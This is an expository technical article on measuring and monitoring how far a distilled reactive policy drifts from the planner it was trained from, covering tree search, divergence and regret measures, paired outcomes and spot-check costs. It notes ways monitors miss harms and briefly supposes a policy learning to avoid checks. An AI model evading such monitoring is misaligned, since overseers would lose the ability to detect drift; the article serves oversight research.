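# Monitoring disagreement between reactive policies and their source planner

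## What a planner is, and how a reactive policy is trained from it

A planner chooses an action for an artificial agent by predicting the results of several options and taking the one that scores best. A reactive policy goes straight from the situation to an action. Because planning is slow, engineers often run a planner many times, record its choices and train a neural network to reproduce them. The network then acts on its own as a reactive policy, but it only approximates the planner. In unfamiliar situations, or after further training, its actions can differ more from what the planner would have chosen, and measuring that difference requires comparing them with the planner's choices.

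The comparison matters most when people rely on the planner's objective, the formula it uses to score outcomes, to keep an agent's behaviour acceptable. They can read that formula and protect it from changes. A network trained on the planner's choices contains only numerical weights fitted to those choices, and no such formula.

### The parts of a planner

Suppose a robot carries meal trays from a hospital kitchen to a ward. The *state* is everything relevant to the decision, including where the robot is, what it carries, and how busy the corridors are. An *action* is a move the robot can make. Outside the kitchen, it can turn left into the main corridor, which takes four minutes, or right into an empty service corridor, which takes seven. A *policy* is any rule that gives an action for each state. The *objective* is the reward or penalty the planner uses to score outcomes. Here it adds one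 point for each minute and 20 points for each collision, and the lowest total is best.

To choose a corridor, the robot needs a *world model*. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between the computer scientist Yann LeCun and James Manyika of Google, describes this as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent chance of a collision in the main corridor during visiting hours and a 1 percent chance at night. During visiting hours, a left turn has an expected cost of 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 points and a right turn costs 7, so the robot should go right. At night, the left turn's expected cost falls to 4.2 points, so the robot should go left.

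A *planner* is a procedure that makes this kind of choice by predicting the results of several options and scoring them against the objective. *Search* is the process of comparing those options. A *reactive policy* is a trained network that outputs an action directly from the current situation, without looking ahead. If such a network turned left during visiting hours, that would be a *disagreement* with the planner, and the network's *regret*, which is how much worse its action scores under the objective, would be 3 points.

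Two corridors are easy to search, but ten left-or-right choices in a row already give 1,024 routes, and a chess position has about 30 legal moves. Planners therefore stop looking ahead at some point and use a *value estimate*, a learned guess of how well things will go from a given state. A robot that looks two minutes ahead would predict where it will be by then and add the estimated time for the rest of the trip. LeCun and Manyika note that search in games needs one component to propose moves worth exploring and another to evaluate them, because otherwise there are too many possibilities to search.

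### Tree search and the network it trains

The best-documented case of a network trained from a planner is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its single network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value that estimates the current player's chance of winning. Both outputs feed a planner called *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one path at a time.

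Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a compact version of the method for a chess engine released in September 2026. From the current position the program walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + 1.5 × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the probability that the network gives the move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and Q is the average value the search has found after the move. The first term favours moves with a high average value. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

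Suppose a position has had 16 visits. Move A has probability 0.6 and 9 visits, move B has probability 0.2 and 2 visits, and both have an average value of 0.1. The formula gives A a score of 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 and B a score of 0.1 + 0.40 = 0.50. The next path therefore goes through B, which has fewer visits, even though the network gave A three times the probability.

When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program carries that value back up the path, updating the counts and averages and switching to the other player's point of view at each step, then starts again from the top. Braun's example is a move that wins a pawn. The network may rate it highly at first, but after some visits the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average falls, and later visits go to a safer move.

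By the end, the visit counts at the top of the tree record how the moves compare after all this exploration, and they become the training target. In AlphaGo Zero the target probability π for each move is proportional to its visit count raised to a power that controls how sharply the favourite stands out. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value output v with the game's actual result z. The second is a cross-entropy that is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. Minimizing this term is *distillation*, which trains the reactive policy to reproduce the planner's choices, and the search is the network's *source planner*. The third term keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. AlphaGo Zero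 played 4.9 million games this way in about three days, with 1,600 simulated paths for every move.

### LeCun's slow and fast modes

The rules of Go supply the objective, but an agent in the world needs one that somebody has designed. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, put such an objective at the centre of a proposed architecture. Its cost module computes C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The *intrinsic cost* IC consists of hard-wired terms, which for a robot might cover excessive force, dangerous heat, a low battery, or social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. The *trainable critic* TC learns to predict future intrinsic cost from stored experience, so it serves as the value estimate. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Whether anyone knows how to write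 a suitable intrinsic cost is disputed, and *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody yet does.

The agent has two ways of acting. Mode-2 is the planner, and one episode runs as follows:

1. The perception module turns the sensor readings into a state s[0], and the actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
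3. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
4. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a cheap plan.
5. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and plans again from the new situation.

Afterwards the agent stores the states and their costs to train the critic later. Control engineers have long used the same loop, which they call model-predictive control. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives the main difference as the agent learning its world model here. It also contrasts the design with reinforcement learning, where an agent has to act to find out what an action costs. LeCun's agent can compute the predicted cost without acting.

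Mode-1 is the reactive policy. A policy module A takes the state and returns an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), in a single pass that uses neither the world model nor the cost. LeCun includes it because the agent has only one world-model engine and can plan for only one task at a time, whereas several policy modules can run at once.

The agent uses Mode-2 to train Mode-1. It plans, obtains an optimised action ǎ[t] for each step, and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce a divergence D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])) between the planned action and the policy's own. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a talk given a few months before the paper, LeCun (2022) called this step compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1. The compiled policy can act alone or give Mode-2 an initial proposal to improve. The hospital robot, for example, would plan its first few thousand trips and then use the policy to turn without planning.

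### What ends up in the weights

The fixed cost governs Mode-2 directly, since the planner takes an action only because its predicted cost is low. Mode-1 does not use the cost. The robot's policy contains something like "visiting hours, turn right" rather than the 20-point penalty for a collision. The planner worked out that rule from the penalty under particular conditions, and training then fitted it into weights that further training can alter. Locking the intrinsic cost therefore protects the planner's objective but not what the policy has learned from it.

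Machine-learning researchers have a pair of terms for the difference. *Direct optimization* solves the problem at hand when it arises:

a\*(s) = the action with the lowest predicted cost in s

*Amortized optimization* solves many problems beforehand and fits a function f to the answers, choosing its weights φ to minimise the average mismatch between a\*(s) and f(s; φ) over a set of training states. To act, the agent evaluates f. The term comes from accounting, where a large one-time cost is spread over many uses. Here, a large computation done once serves many quick evaluations of f. LeCun also uses the term, describing the policy module as a form of amortized inference. The objective affects f only through the recorded answers a\*(s) for the training states.

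Suppose the hospital fits soft bumpers and lowers the collision penalty from 20 points to 5. During visiting hours, the left turn's total is now 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points, below the right turn's 7, so a planner with the new objective turns left on the next trip. The policy keeps turning right until someone retrains it. LeCun's paper argues for objectives over programmed behaviours partly because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change, while a fixed behaviour may stop making sense. Distilling a planner into a policy loses some of that adaptability.

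The policy also behaves less predictably in states unlike those it trained on, where its action depends on how the network generalises. But a planner can be riskier in other ways. With enough computing time, it can arrive at an action nobody has seen it take, and if its objective has a flaw, a thorough search is likely to find it. A policy's behaviour tends to stay near its training examples. Most strong systems combine the two kinds of optimization. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, the search is direct, but the move probabilities and values that guide it are amortized.

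### How much the copy loses

Game programs allow a clean measurement, because the same network can play with its search switched on or off. Strength is usually given in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three times in four. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero both ways in a tournament, and Braun did the same for the 2026 chess engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero. The studies used different pools of opponents, so the ratings below can be compared within each row, but between rows only for the middle two.

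| Program | Network alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Braun's engine (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |

Some of these gaps overstate what distillation loses. Braun's network learned from searches of 300 to 800 visits, but the 3,251 rating comes from a much deeper search. The engine rates 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 2,925 with 1,000. The network alone therefore rates between 800 and 1,300 points below a search of roughly the teacher's size, which is still a very large gap.

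A planner's choice of move depends on how long it searches. Braun compared a 600-visit search with a 10,000-visit search that used the same network, and the two picked the same best move in only 72.4 percent of positions. Saying that a policy disagrees with its planner therefore means little without saying how long the planner searched.

Larger networks narrow the gap but don't close it. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion move evaluations from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. In their tournament, the network earned a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that supplied the evaluations. They concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach".

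The policy loses more of the planner's skill on positions where the right move depends on what happens several steps later. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, August 2026) tested Leela's strongest released network, without any search, on positions with a forced checkmate. The network solved 99.9 percent of mates in one move, 92.6 percent of mates in three, 77.2 percent of mates in four and 58.0 percent of mates in five. An average agreement rate over ordinary positions would hide most of this decline.

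### Two causes of drift

Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches between imitating a search and playing well without one. The first is that the training target, the search's visit counts, is a noisy proxy for the move that would win most often for a player that cannot search.

Part of the noise comes from the way the search works. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing moves with high estimated value and staying close to the network's earlier probabilities. The pull toward the earlier probabilities weakens roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so after a short search the target still partly reflects them. A strong move found late may need many more visits before the counts reflect it, and a move that the search never tried gets no weight in the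 target.

Even a perfect search could choose an action that is wrong for a policy that cannot search. Suppose the hospital planner sends the robot through a narrow gap between two trolleys, because it will keep planning and can steer precisely all the way through. A policy that steers less precisely might do better to go round. Some disagreement with the planner is therefore desirable, at least as long as the policy is acting alone.

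The second mismatch is in the states. The training examples come from the planner's games or trips, so they contain the states that a planner reaches. Once the policy acts alone, its small errors take it to other states. For example, the robot swings a little wide at a corner and ends up close to the laundry carts. The planner always avoided that position, so the examples hardly cover it, and the policy's next action is less reliable and may take the robot further off course. A *drifted state* is one that the policy reaches by its own actions and that the planner's examples rarely covered. The problem also occurs outside chess. *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (2025) reports that when a planner acts during training, the collected data diverge from the policy's actual behaviour, and that this harms both the world model and the policy.

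The natural remedy for the second mismatch is to train the policy on states it reaches itself. Miłosz and colleagues addressed both mismatches by letting the searchless network play itself and rewarding it for results instead of for matching the search. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, and its accuracy on mates in four had risen from 77 to 81 percent. They warn that the best of many tried settings will look somewhat better than it is. The gain is small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds. The run was too short to show how much of the gap the two mismatches explain, but a good part of the rest may reflect limits on what a network can compute in a single pass.

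In one control run, they trained a copy of the network on chess puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, more than in any other run, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. This matters for measuring drift because a policy can match the right answers more often on a chosen set of test positions and still get worse at the task.

### Three safeguards

Researchers can use the planner to catch or correct drift in three ways. A *spot check* runs the planner on a sample of the policy's decisions and compares its choices with the policy's. *Escalation* passes a decision from the reactive policy to the planner when a condition, called the *trigger*, is met. *Relabeling* runs the planner on stored states, including drifted ones, to get new training targets for the policy.

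As of December 2026, all three appear to have been only proposed as ways to make sure that a policy still serves the objective its planner was given. The machinery exists for other purposes. In *Back on Track* (October 2026), a monitor watches a robot's policy and brings in a planner when the policy stops making progress. The planner makes a short correction and returns control. Because that monitor measures only progress toward finishing the task, it would not step in if the robot shoved visitors aside but still finished on time.

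## How to measure disagreement between policy and planner

A spot check gives the reactive policy's action and the planner's action for the same state. To measure disagreement, engineers can count how often the actions differ, compare the action probabilities, calculate how much worse the policy's action scores, or let the policy and planner each finish the task and compare the results. The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

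### Different actions

The *disagreement rate* is the share of checked states in which the two actions differ:

rate = (number of states where f(s) ≠ a\*(s)) / (number of states checked)

Here f(s) is the policy's action and a\*(s) is the planner's. The rate is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only the planner's final choice. Ruoss and colleagues reported its complement, the share of positions in which a network picked Stockfish's move. In one set of tests, a network trained to predict the value of every move matched Stockfish in 63.0 percent of positions, and a network trained only to copy Stockfish's choice matched it in 56.7 percent. The gap was wider on puzzles, which require a whole sequence of correct moves. The value-trained network solved 83.3 percent of them and the copying network 65.7 percent.

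When several moves had the same value, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily labelled one as best and counted the network as wrong if it played another. *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) avoids this by counting an action as correct if it begins any optimal path to the goal, but the planner then has to find every optimal action instead of just one.

Their paper also calculates how small error rates add up. A policy that is right in 95 percent of states in the 15-puzzle, the sliding-tile game, has only a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent, chance of producing an optimal 50-move solution. But a wrong slide may add just two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, and it counts the same in the error rate as a mistake that can't be undone.

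When the action is a steering angle or a motor force, the policy and the planner almost never choose exactly the same value, so engineers measure the distance between their choices instead. A common measure is the root-mean-square distance, √((1/d) Σ (fᵢ − a\*ᵢ)²), where f is the policy's action, a\* is the planner's, and d is the number of components in each. This distance depends on the units and doesn't account for what lies in each direction. For example, if a laundry cart stands in front of the hospital robot and the planner steers left around it, a policy that steers right around it is further from the planner than one that drives straight into the cart.

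### Divergence between distributions

Many planners and policies produce a probability for each action. With π for the search's probabilities and p for the network's, the usual comparison is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which has two directions:

forward: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

reverse: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / π(a))

The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the distributions match. *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains that the forward divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for an action the planner uses approaches zero, and the reverse divergence grows without limit as the planner's probability for an action the policy uses approaches zero. *TMPO* (2026) adds that an action the policy never takes contributes nothing to the reverse divergence, however much probability the planner gives it.

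Suppose the search at the laundry cart uses 2 percent of its visits on driving straight before it finds the collision, and splits the rest between left and right. One policy nearly always goes left, while another spreads its probability over all three actions.

| | Left | Right | Straight on | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
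| Spread-out policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The spread-out policy is closer to the planner by forward divergence, even though the policy's most likely action is to hit the cart. The one-sided policy is closer by reverse divergence. Reverse divergence is better for detecting whether a policy will do things its planner would not, while forward divergence is better for finding good options that the policy has lost.

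The direction also matters in training. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) notes that both directions have the same optimum when the policy can represent the planner's distribution exactly, but different ones when it can't. If the planner is split between steering left and right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles will centre it between the two under the forward divergence, and on one of them under the reverse. The cross-entropy in AlphaGo Zero's loss equals the forward divergence plus a term that training can't change. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that the reverse divergence tends to make a student more concentrated than its teacher, although its analysis predicts the opposite when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat. A policy's confidence therefore depends partly on its training loss, so it isn't a reliable measure of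 the planner's confidence.

Some robot-control systems build the reverse divergence into training. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) requires KL(p‖μ) to stay below a fixed limit, where μ is the planner's distribution as stored during earlier steps, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) similarly penalizes actions that are improbable under μ. Both methods aim to keep the policy away from actions the stored data don't cover. But the stored distribution in *TD-M(PC)²* is a weighted mixture of the planner's past versions. A policy can stay close to that mixture and still differ from what the planner would choose now, so a monitor has to run the planner again.

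Tree search creates a further difficulty, because its probabilities are visit counts. A network normally gives every legal move some probability, and if the search left even one of those moves untried, the reverse divergence is infinite. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* avoids dividing by zero by adding one visit to every action:

π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

where n(a) is the number of visits to action a, |A| is the number of actions and N is the total number of visits. With 30 legal moves and 50 visits, every probability is a multiple of 1/80. The paper also bounds how far these rounded probabilities can lie from the smooth distribution they approximate, assuming that distribution stays fixed during the search. The limit is (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), or 0.36 for 50 visits and 0.035 for 800. After a short search, some of the measured divergence may come from rounding.

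A very small divergence is still informative. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses for a similar purpose, a forward divergence of 0.02 guarantees that no action's probability differs by more than √(0.02/2) = 0.1 between policy and planner. Large values are harder to interpret, because a large value can come entirely from an action the planner would take 2% of the time.

### Regret

Regret measures the difference in the planner's own currency:

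regret(s) = Q(s, a\*(s)) − Q(s, f(s))

Q(s, a) is the expected total score from taking action a and then following the planner. The hospital robot's objective counts costs, so the order of subtraction is reversed in that case. The planner has to score the policy's action as well as its own, which may require extra search if it has barely explored that action.

Chess programmers have long used a version of regret called centipawn loss, which is measured in hundredths of a pawn. *Zugwise* (2026), a system for reading handwritten chess scoresheets, uses it to judge whether a move it has read is plausible. It computes max(0, V\* − V), where V\* is the score of the engine's unrestricted search and V is the score when the search must start with the candidate move. The restricted search sometimes gives the higher score, in which case the formula sets the loss to zero.

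Clipping negative regrets to zero is reasonable for reading scoresheets, but a monitor that does the same will overstate small regrets. When two moves are equally good, random scoring errors make about half the measured regrets positive and half negative. Clipping sets the negative half to zero, so the average is positive. Negative values may also mark states where the policy found a better move than the planner did, so they are worth keeping. Missing scores also need care. The engine in *Zugwise* could not score about 4 percent of the candidate moves, and a move without a score gets no penalty, the best possible result. A spot-check system that drops every search that runs out of time has the same flaw, and the states it drops are probably the hardest ones.

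Disagreement should be measured in the units of the objective, which in chess means the chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues convert centipawns c into a winning chance of 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)) percent. By that formula, losing 100 centipawns in a level position lowers the chance from 50 to 40.9 percent, while dropping from 900 centipawns ahead to 800 lowers it only from 96.5 to 95.0 percent. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of how well language models play, classifies errors by the drop in winning chance, with 10 percentage points for an inaccuracy, 20 for a mistake and 30 for a blunder.

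### From single decisions to total loss

Regret has a property that neither the disagreement rate nor the KL divergence shares, which is that it adds up to the policy's whole loss. For a task of T decisions,

J(planner) − J(policy) = T × (average regret over the states the policy visits)

where J is the expected total score. This is a form of the *performance-difference identity*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove it in this form for a policy trained from any expert whose action values are available.

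To see why it holds, suppose the policy makes the first k decisions and the planner makes the rest, and call the expected score J(k). Then J(0) is the planner's score and J(T) is the policy's. Moving from J(k) to J(k + 1) gives the policy one more decision, which lowers the expected score by the policy's expected regret in the state it has reached by then. These T changes add up to the full difference between the two scores.

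States where the two agree have no regret, so the identity can also be written as

loss = T × (disagreement rate) × (average regret per disagreement)

The expected loss from disagreement depends on both how often a policy disagrees with the planner and how much it loses each time. Suppose policy A disagrees in 20 percent of states and loses 0.001 points each time, while policy B disagrees in 0.1 percent of states and loses 0.9 points each time. A's expected loss per decision is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 points, and B's is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 points. B's expected loss is therefore 4.5 times as large, even though A disagrees 200 times as often.

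Bastani and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which the policy that disagrees less with the expert earns far less reward. The expert earns T points. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert in only a few states, a share that shrinks as the task gets longer, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in a constant share of states but earns within a fraction of a point of the expert's total. The rewards differ because of what Bastani and colleagues call critical states, where one wrong action forfeits all later reward. When they trained decision trees to copy a network, they weighted each state by the most reward a wrong action there could lose. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of those from a method that counted all mistakes equally.

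The identity holds only if the states come from the policy's own runs. Averaging the same regrets over states from the planner's runs leaves out the states the policy drifts into. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned neural networks that had learned various control tasks into readable lists of rules. On a simulated moon landing, the rules agreed with the network more often as he made them finer, but he measured agreement on states the network had visited. When the rules flew the lander, they crashed it nearly every time, with average scores between −467 and −240 against the network's 221.

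### A tighter guarantee from the same identity

Engineers would like to turn measured disagreement into a guarantee about loss. The standard bound uses only the rate ε:

loss ≤ 2R ε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later reward count slightly less than the one before. The bound treats every disagreement as if it lost as much reward as any action could. With R and γ both at 0.99, that maximum loss is 198 points per disagreement, and the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the policy disagrees in fewer than about five states per million.

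Garrido-Merchán's *advantage-gap certificate* uses the actual effect of each disagreement on the expected score instead of assuming the worst case. It applies the identity above with the roles swapped, using the teacher's visits and the student's values. For each state where student and teacher disagree, it takes the absolute difference that the teacher's action would make to the student's expected score and multiplies it by how often the teacher visits the state. It then adds up the results and divides by 1 − γ. Garrido-Merchán tested the certificate on a game in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The teacher was a trained network, not a planner, but the mathematics applies to any reference policy. The table gives typical values over 15 training runs, and the best possible score in the game is 0.81.

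| Student | Disagreement rate | Worst-case bound | Advantage-gap bound | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a well-trained teacher | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From an undertrained teacher | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| The same student after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the well-trained teacher, the certificate was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. The worst-case bound was 994, which is uninformative in a game where no one can score more than 0.81. The certificate was 0.073, exactly the amount by which the student outscored the teacher. The match was exact because the student's action was at least as good as the teacher's in every state where they differed, so no positive and negative terms cancelled.

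The last two rows show why agreement should not be a goal in itself. Garrido-Merchán let a program edit the student's rules and keep only the edits that raised the student's score. The edited student won every game, even though its disagreement with the teacher went up.

The factor of 13,700 is unlikely to hold in other settings. It comes from a setting where the disagreements were harmless, and the certificate gets looser as disagreements move to states where more is at stake. Computing it exactly also required complete knowledge of the game's rules and all 16,944 reachable states. For a robot in a hospital, engineers would have to estimate these quantities from samples, so the result would have a margin of error.

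### Paired task outcomes

The most direct test is to let the policy and the planner each do the whole task from the same starting point. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, developed a careful version of this to find out how far they could shorten a planner's search. Their framework, SufficientPlan, compares a short search with a full one, but the formula works just as well for a policy and its planner:

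D = Y(reference) − Y(candidate)

Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and D is the reference's Y minus the candidate's. An episode is *broken* if only the reference succeeded (D = 1) and *rescued* if only the candidate did (D = −1). The average of D is the reference's success rate minus the candidate's. Because both run from the same starting positions, an easy batch of positions doesn't favour either one.

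One test used Push-T, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner proposes 300 action sequences, scores them, and uses the best to propose the next 300. The full search ran 30 rounds and scored 9,000 sequences, while the short search ran 8 rounds and scored 2,400. Their opening actions differed in all 100 episodes, by a root-mean-square distance of 0.351 in the task's own action units. Each search succeeded in two episodes where the other failed, so both had a success rate of 96 percent despite a disagreement rate of 100 percent.

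Two planners can have equal success rates in a small sample even if their true rates differ, so SufficientPlan also calculates the probability that the candidate's true success rate is no more than two percentage points below the reference's. Its weak prior adds half an episode to each count of broken, rescued and unchanged episodes, and it certifies a search budget when the probability reaches 95 percent. In one task, a search of 300 sequences succeeded in 83 of 100 episodes and the full search in 85. That difference is within the tolerance, but with 12 broken and 10 rescued episodes, the probability was only 50.3 percent. A search of 600 sequences, with 6 broken and 13 rescued episodes, reached 98.1 percent and was certified.

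Across 16 combinations of planner and task, the certified budgets ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the full search and averaged 30 percent. On new episodes, 14 of the 16 stayed within two points of full planning, and the other two fell short by three and six points. The procedure checks the evidence at several stages and can stop early, which carries some risk. Two certificates issued after 20 episodes, each at 95.6 percent, fell to 51.0 and 79.9 percent when Li and colleagues included the other 80 episodes. A procedure that checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result should require stronger evidence to stop early.

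In the same Push-T tests, the network that supplies the planner's initial proposals succeeded in 83 percent of episodes when it acted as a reactive policy, without search. That is 13 points lower than the full search. Comparing success rates doesn't depend on how the planner scores actions, but it doesn't show which decisions caused the failures. It also requires whole episodes from identical starting points, which is easy in simulation but difficult on a hospital ward.

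Outcomes also depend on the test conditions. Miłosz and colleagues note that the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess but 2,299 in a tournament of engines. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that engines may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Similarly, a policy that does as well as its planner in an empty corridor may do worse than the planner in a crowded one.

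### The planner's disagreement with itself

Most planners do not give the same answer every time. Many sample candidate actions at random, and nearly all change some of their choices when they search for longer. The disagreement between two runs of the same planner is the *noise floor*, and a policy's disagreement with the planner means little without a comparison to that floor.

Suppose the hospital planner, run twice with different random seeds, picks different actions in 12 percent of states. A policy that disagrees with the first run in 14 percent of states is then almost as close to that run as the second run is. An alarm set at 10 percent disagreement would go off even if the second run replaced the policy.

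To find the floor, engineers can plan at least twice, with new seeds, in each of a set of states from the policy's own runs, then apply the measure they intend to use on the policy. For regret, they score the second run's action with the first run's estimates. For outcomes, they pair the planner with itself and count the episodes whose outcomes change. Some of the 22 changed outcomes in the 300-sequence test above might also have changed between two full searches. Engineers then set the threshold above the range that the reruns produce, and do the same for any threshold for handing control back to the planner.

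A single average disagreement rate can hide which disagreements matter. In a corridor with one open side, every rerun of the planner may choose the same action, so a policy that chooses another deserves attention even if the overall rate looks normal. At the laundry cart, the reruns may split evenly between left and right, so disagreement about which side to take is not a sign of a problem.

Longer searches are usually better, so differences between short and long searches are not all noise. Braun's chess engine still gained 137 Elo points when it went from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move. A search of the length that produced the policy's training examples is the fair reference for measuring how faithfully the policy copied its source planner, but a longer search is a better reference for measuring how well the policy acts.

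Engineers can also suppress the randomness, which makes measurements repeatable but can hide how uncertain a choice was. *LLM CHESS* ran Stockfish on a single processor thread to a fixed depth of 20 half-moves to keep its scores consistent. When Li and colleagues gave two implementations of the same planner identical random numbers, the selected actions matched exactly at 9,000 sequences. This match shows that the implementations are equivalent, but a new seed could still lead to a different action.

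### What regret leaves out

Regret is computed from the planner's own estimates, so it does not reveal errors that the policy and planner share. If the world model estimates a 1 percent chance of collision when the true chance is 30 percent, a policy that makes the same mistake has zero regret. Such shared errors are likely when the policy and planner rely on the same network. The performance-difference identity does not solve this problem because it assumes correct values.

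The scores can also fail to show whether a move brings a win closer. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, whether it took three moves or five. In one game their program passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. Since it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans with zero regret on this scale, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it had been certain to win. They solved the problem by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

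Regret misses anything the objective leaves out, which is the larger gap for anyone concerned with an agent's values. The hospital robot's objective counts minutes and collisions. Suppose two night routes both take seven minutes, but one passes the patients' bedrooms. If the planner happens to take the quiet route and the policy takes the other, regret is zero every night, while a simple count of different actions would show the change immediately. A total can also hide a trade-off between things the objective does count. A policy that saves two minutes but raises the chance of a collision by 10 percentage points leaves the total unchanged, because the added collision risk (0.1 × 20 points) cancels the two minutes saved.

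The best routine check on performance is regret measured on the states the policy itself visits. Paired outcomes can serve as an occasional test that doesn't rely on the planner's scores. The disagreement rate is still useful as a sign of change that takes little compute. A jump from 5 to 15 percent between two versions of a policy is worth investigating, even though neither figure shows how much worse the policy performs than the planner.

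In a check on values, the largest single regrets matter more than the mean, because a policy like B can look excellent on nearly every decision. Engineers should record each term of the objective separately, so that saved minutes can't offset collisions, and use the reverse KL divergence to find actions that the planner would almost never take. They should also have people review some of the zero-regret disagreements that recur more often than the noise floor would explain. Both actions score the same in those cases, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them, but a nurse who saw the two night routes on a map could tell which is acceptable.

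## Spot-checking actions by rerunning the planner

Every spot check requires a slow search, so engineers can check only some of the policy's decisions. Their findings depend on how many decisions they check and which ones.

A spot check has four steps:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the monitoring software decides whether to check it. In the simplest scheme, every decision has the same probability p of a check.
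2. The software saves the state exactly as the policy received it, along with the action and the current versions of the policy, world model and objective.
3. The planner searches from the saved state. It shouldn't use the policy's action as its first proposal, as LeCun's Mode-2 can, because a short search may settle close to where it began.
4. The software compares the two actions, using whichever measure the engineers have chosen. It records the result or, if the difference exceeds a threshold, stops the robot, alerts a person or lets the planner decide.

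A check can stop the robot from taking a wrong action only if the planner's search finishes before the robot moves. A check that only records the result can run overnight, when other computers are free, but that is too late to prevent a turn into the wrong corridor. Choosing actions at random also makes the checks hard to predict, in case the policy has learned to avoid them.

### Cost and time to the first catch

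Let c be the cost of one search, counted in forward passes of the policy network. An unchecked action costs one pass and a checked action costs 1 + c, so the average cost per action is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 + c) = 1 + pc

In tree search, c is roughly the number of simulated paths, because each path needs about one pass of the network. AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 paths per move, so its c is about 1,600. With c = 1,000 and p = 1 percent, the average is 11 passes per action, which is eleven times the compute needed without checks. To limit the extra compute to 10 percent, engineers could check only one action in 10,000.

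Suppose a fraction q of the policy's actions diverges from the planner's by more than the threshold. Each action has a probability pq of both diverging and being checked, so the first catch takes 1/(pq) actions on average. If p is 1 percent and q is 1 in 10,000, that is a million actions. The chance of catching nothing in N actions is (1 − pq)ᴺ, which is still 37 percent after a million actions and 5 percent after three million. A hospital robot that adjusts its steering ten times a second makes a million decisions in 28 hours of driving. If the engineers care only about its choice of corridor, and it makes 200 of those choices a day, reaching a million takes almost 14 years.

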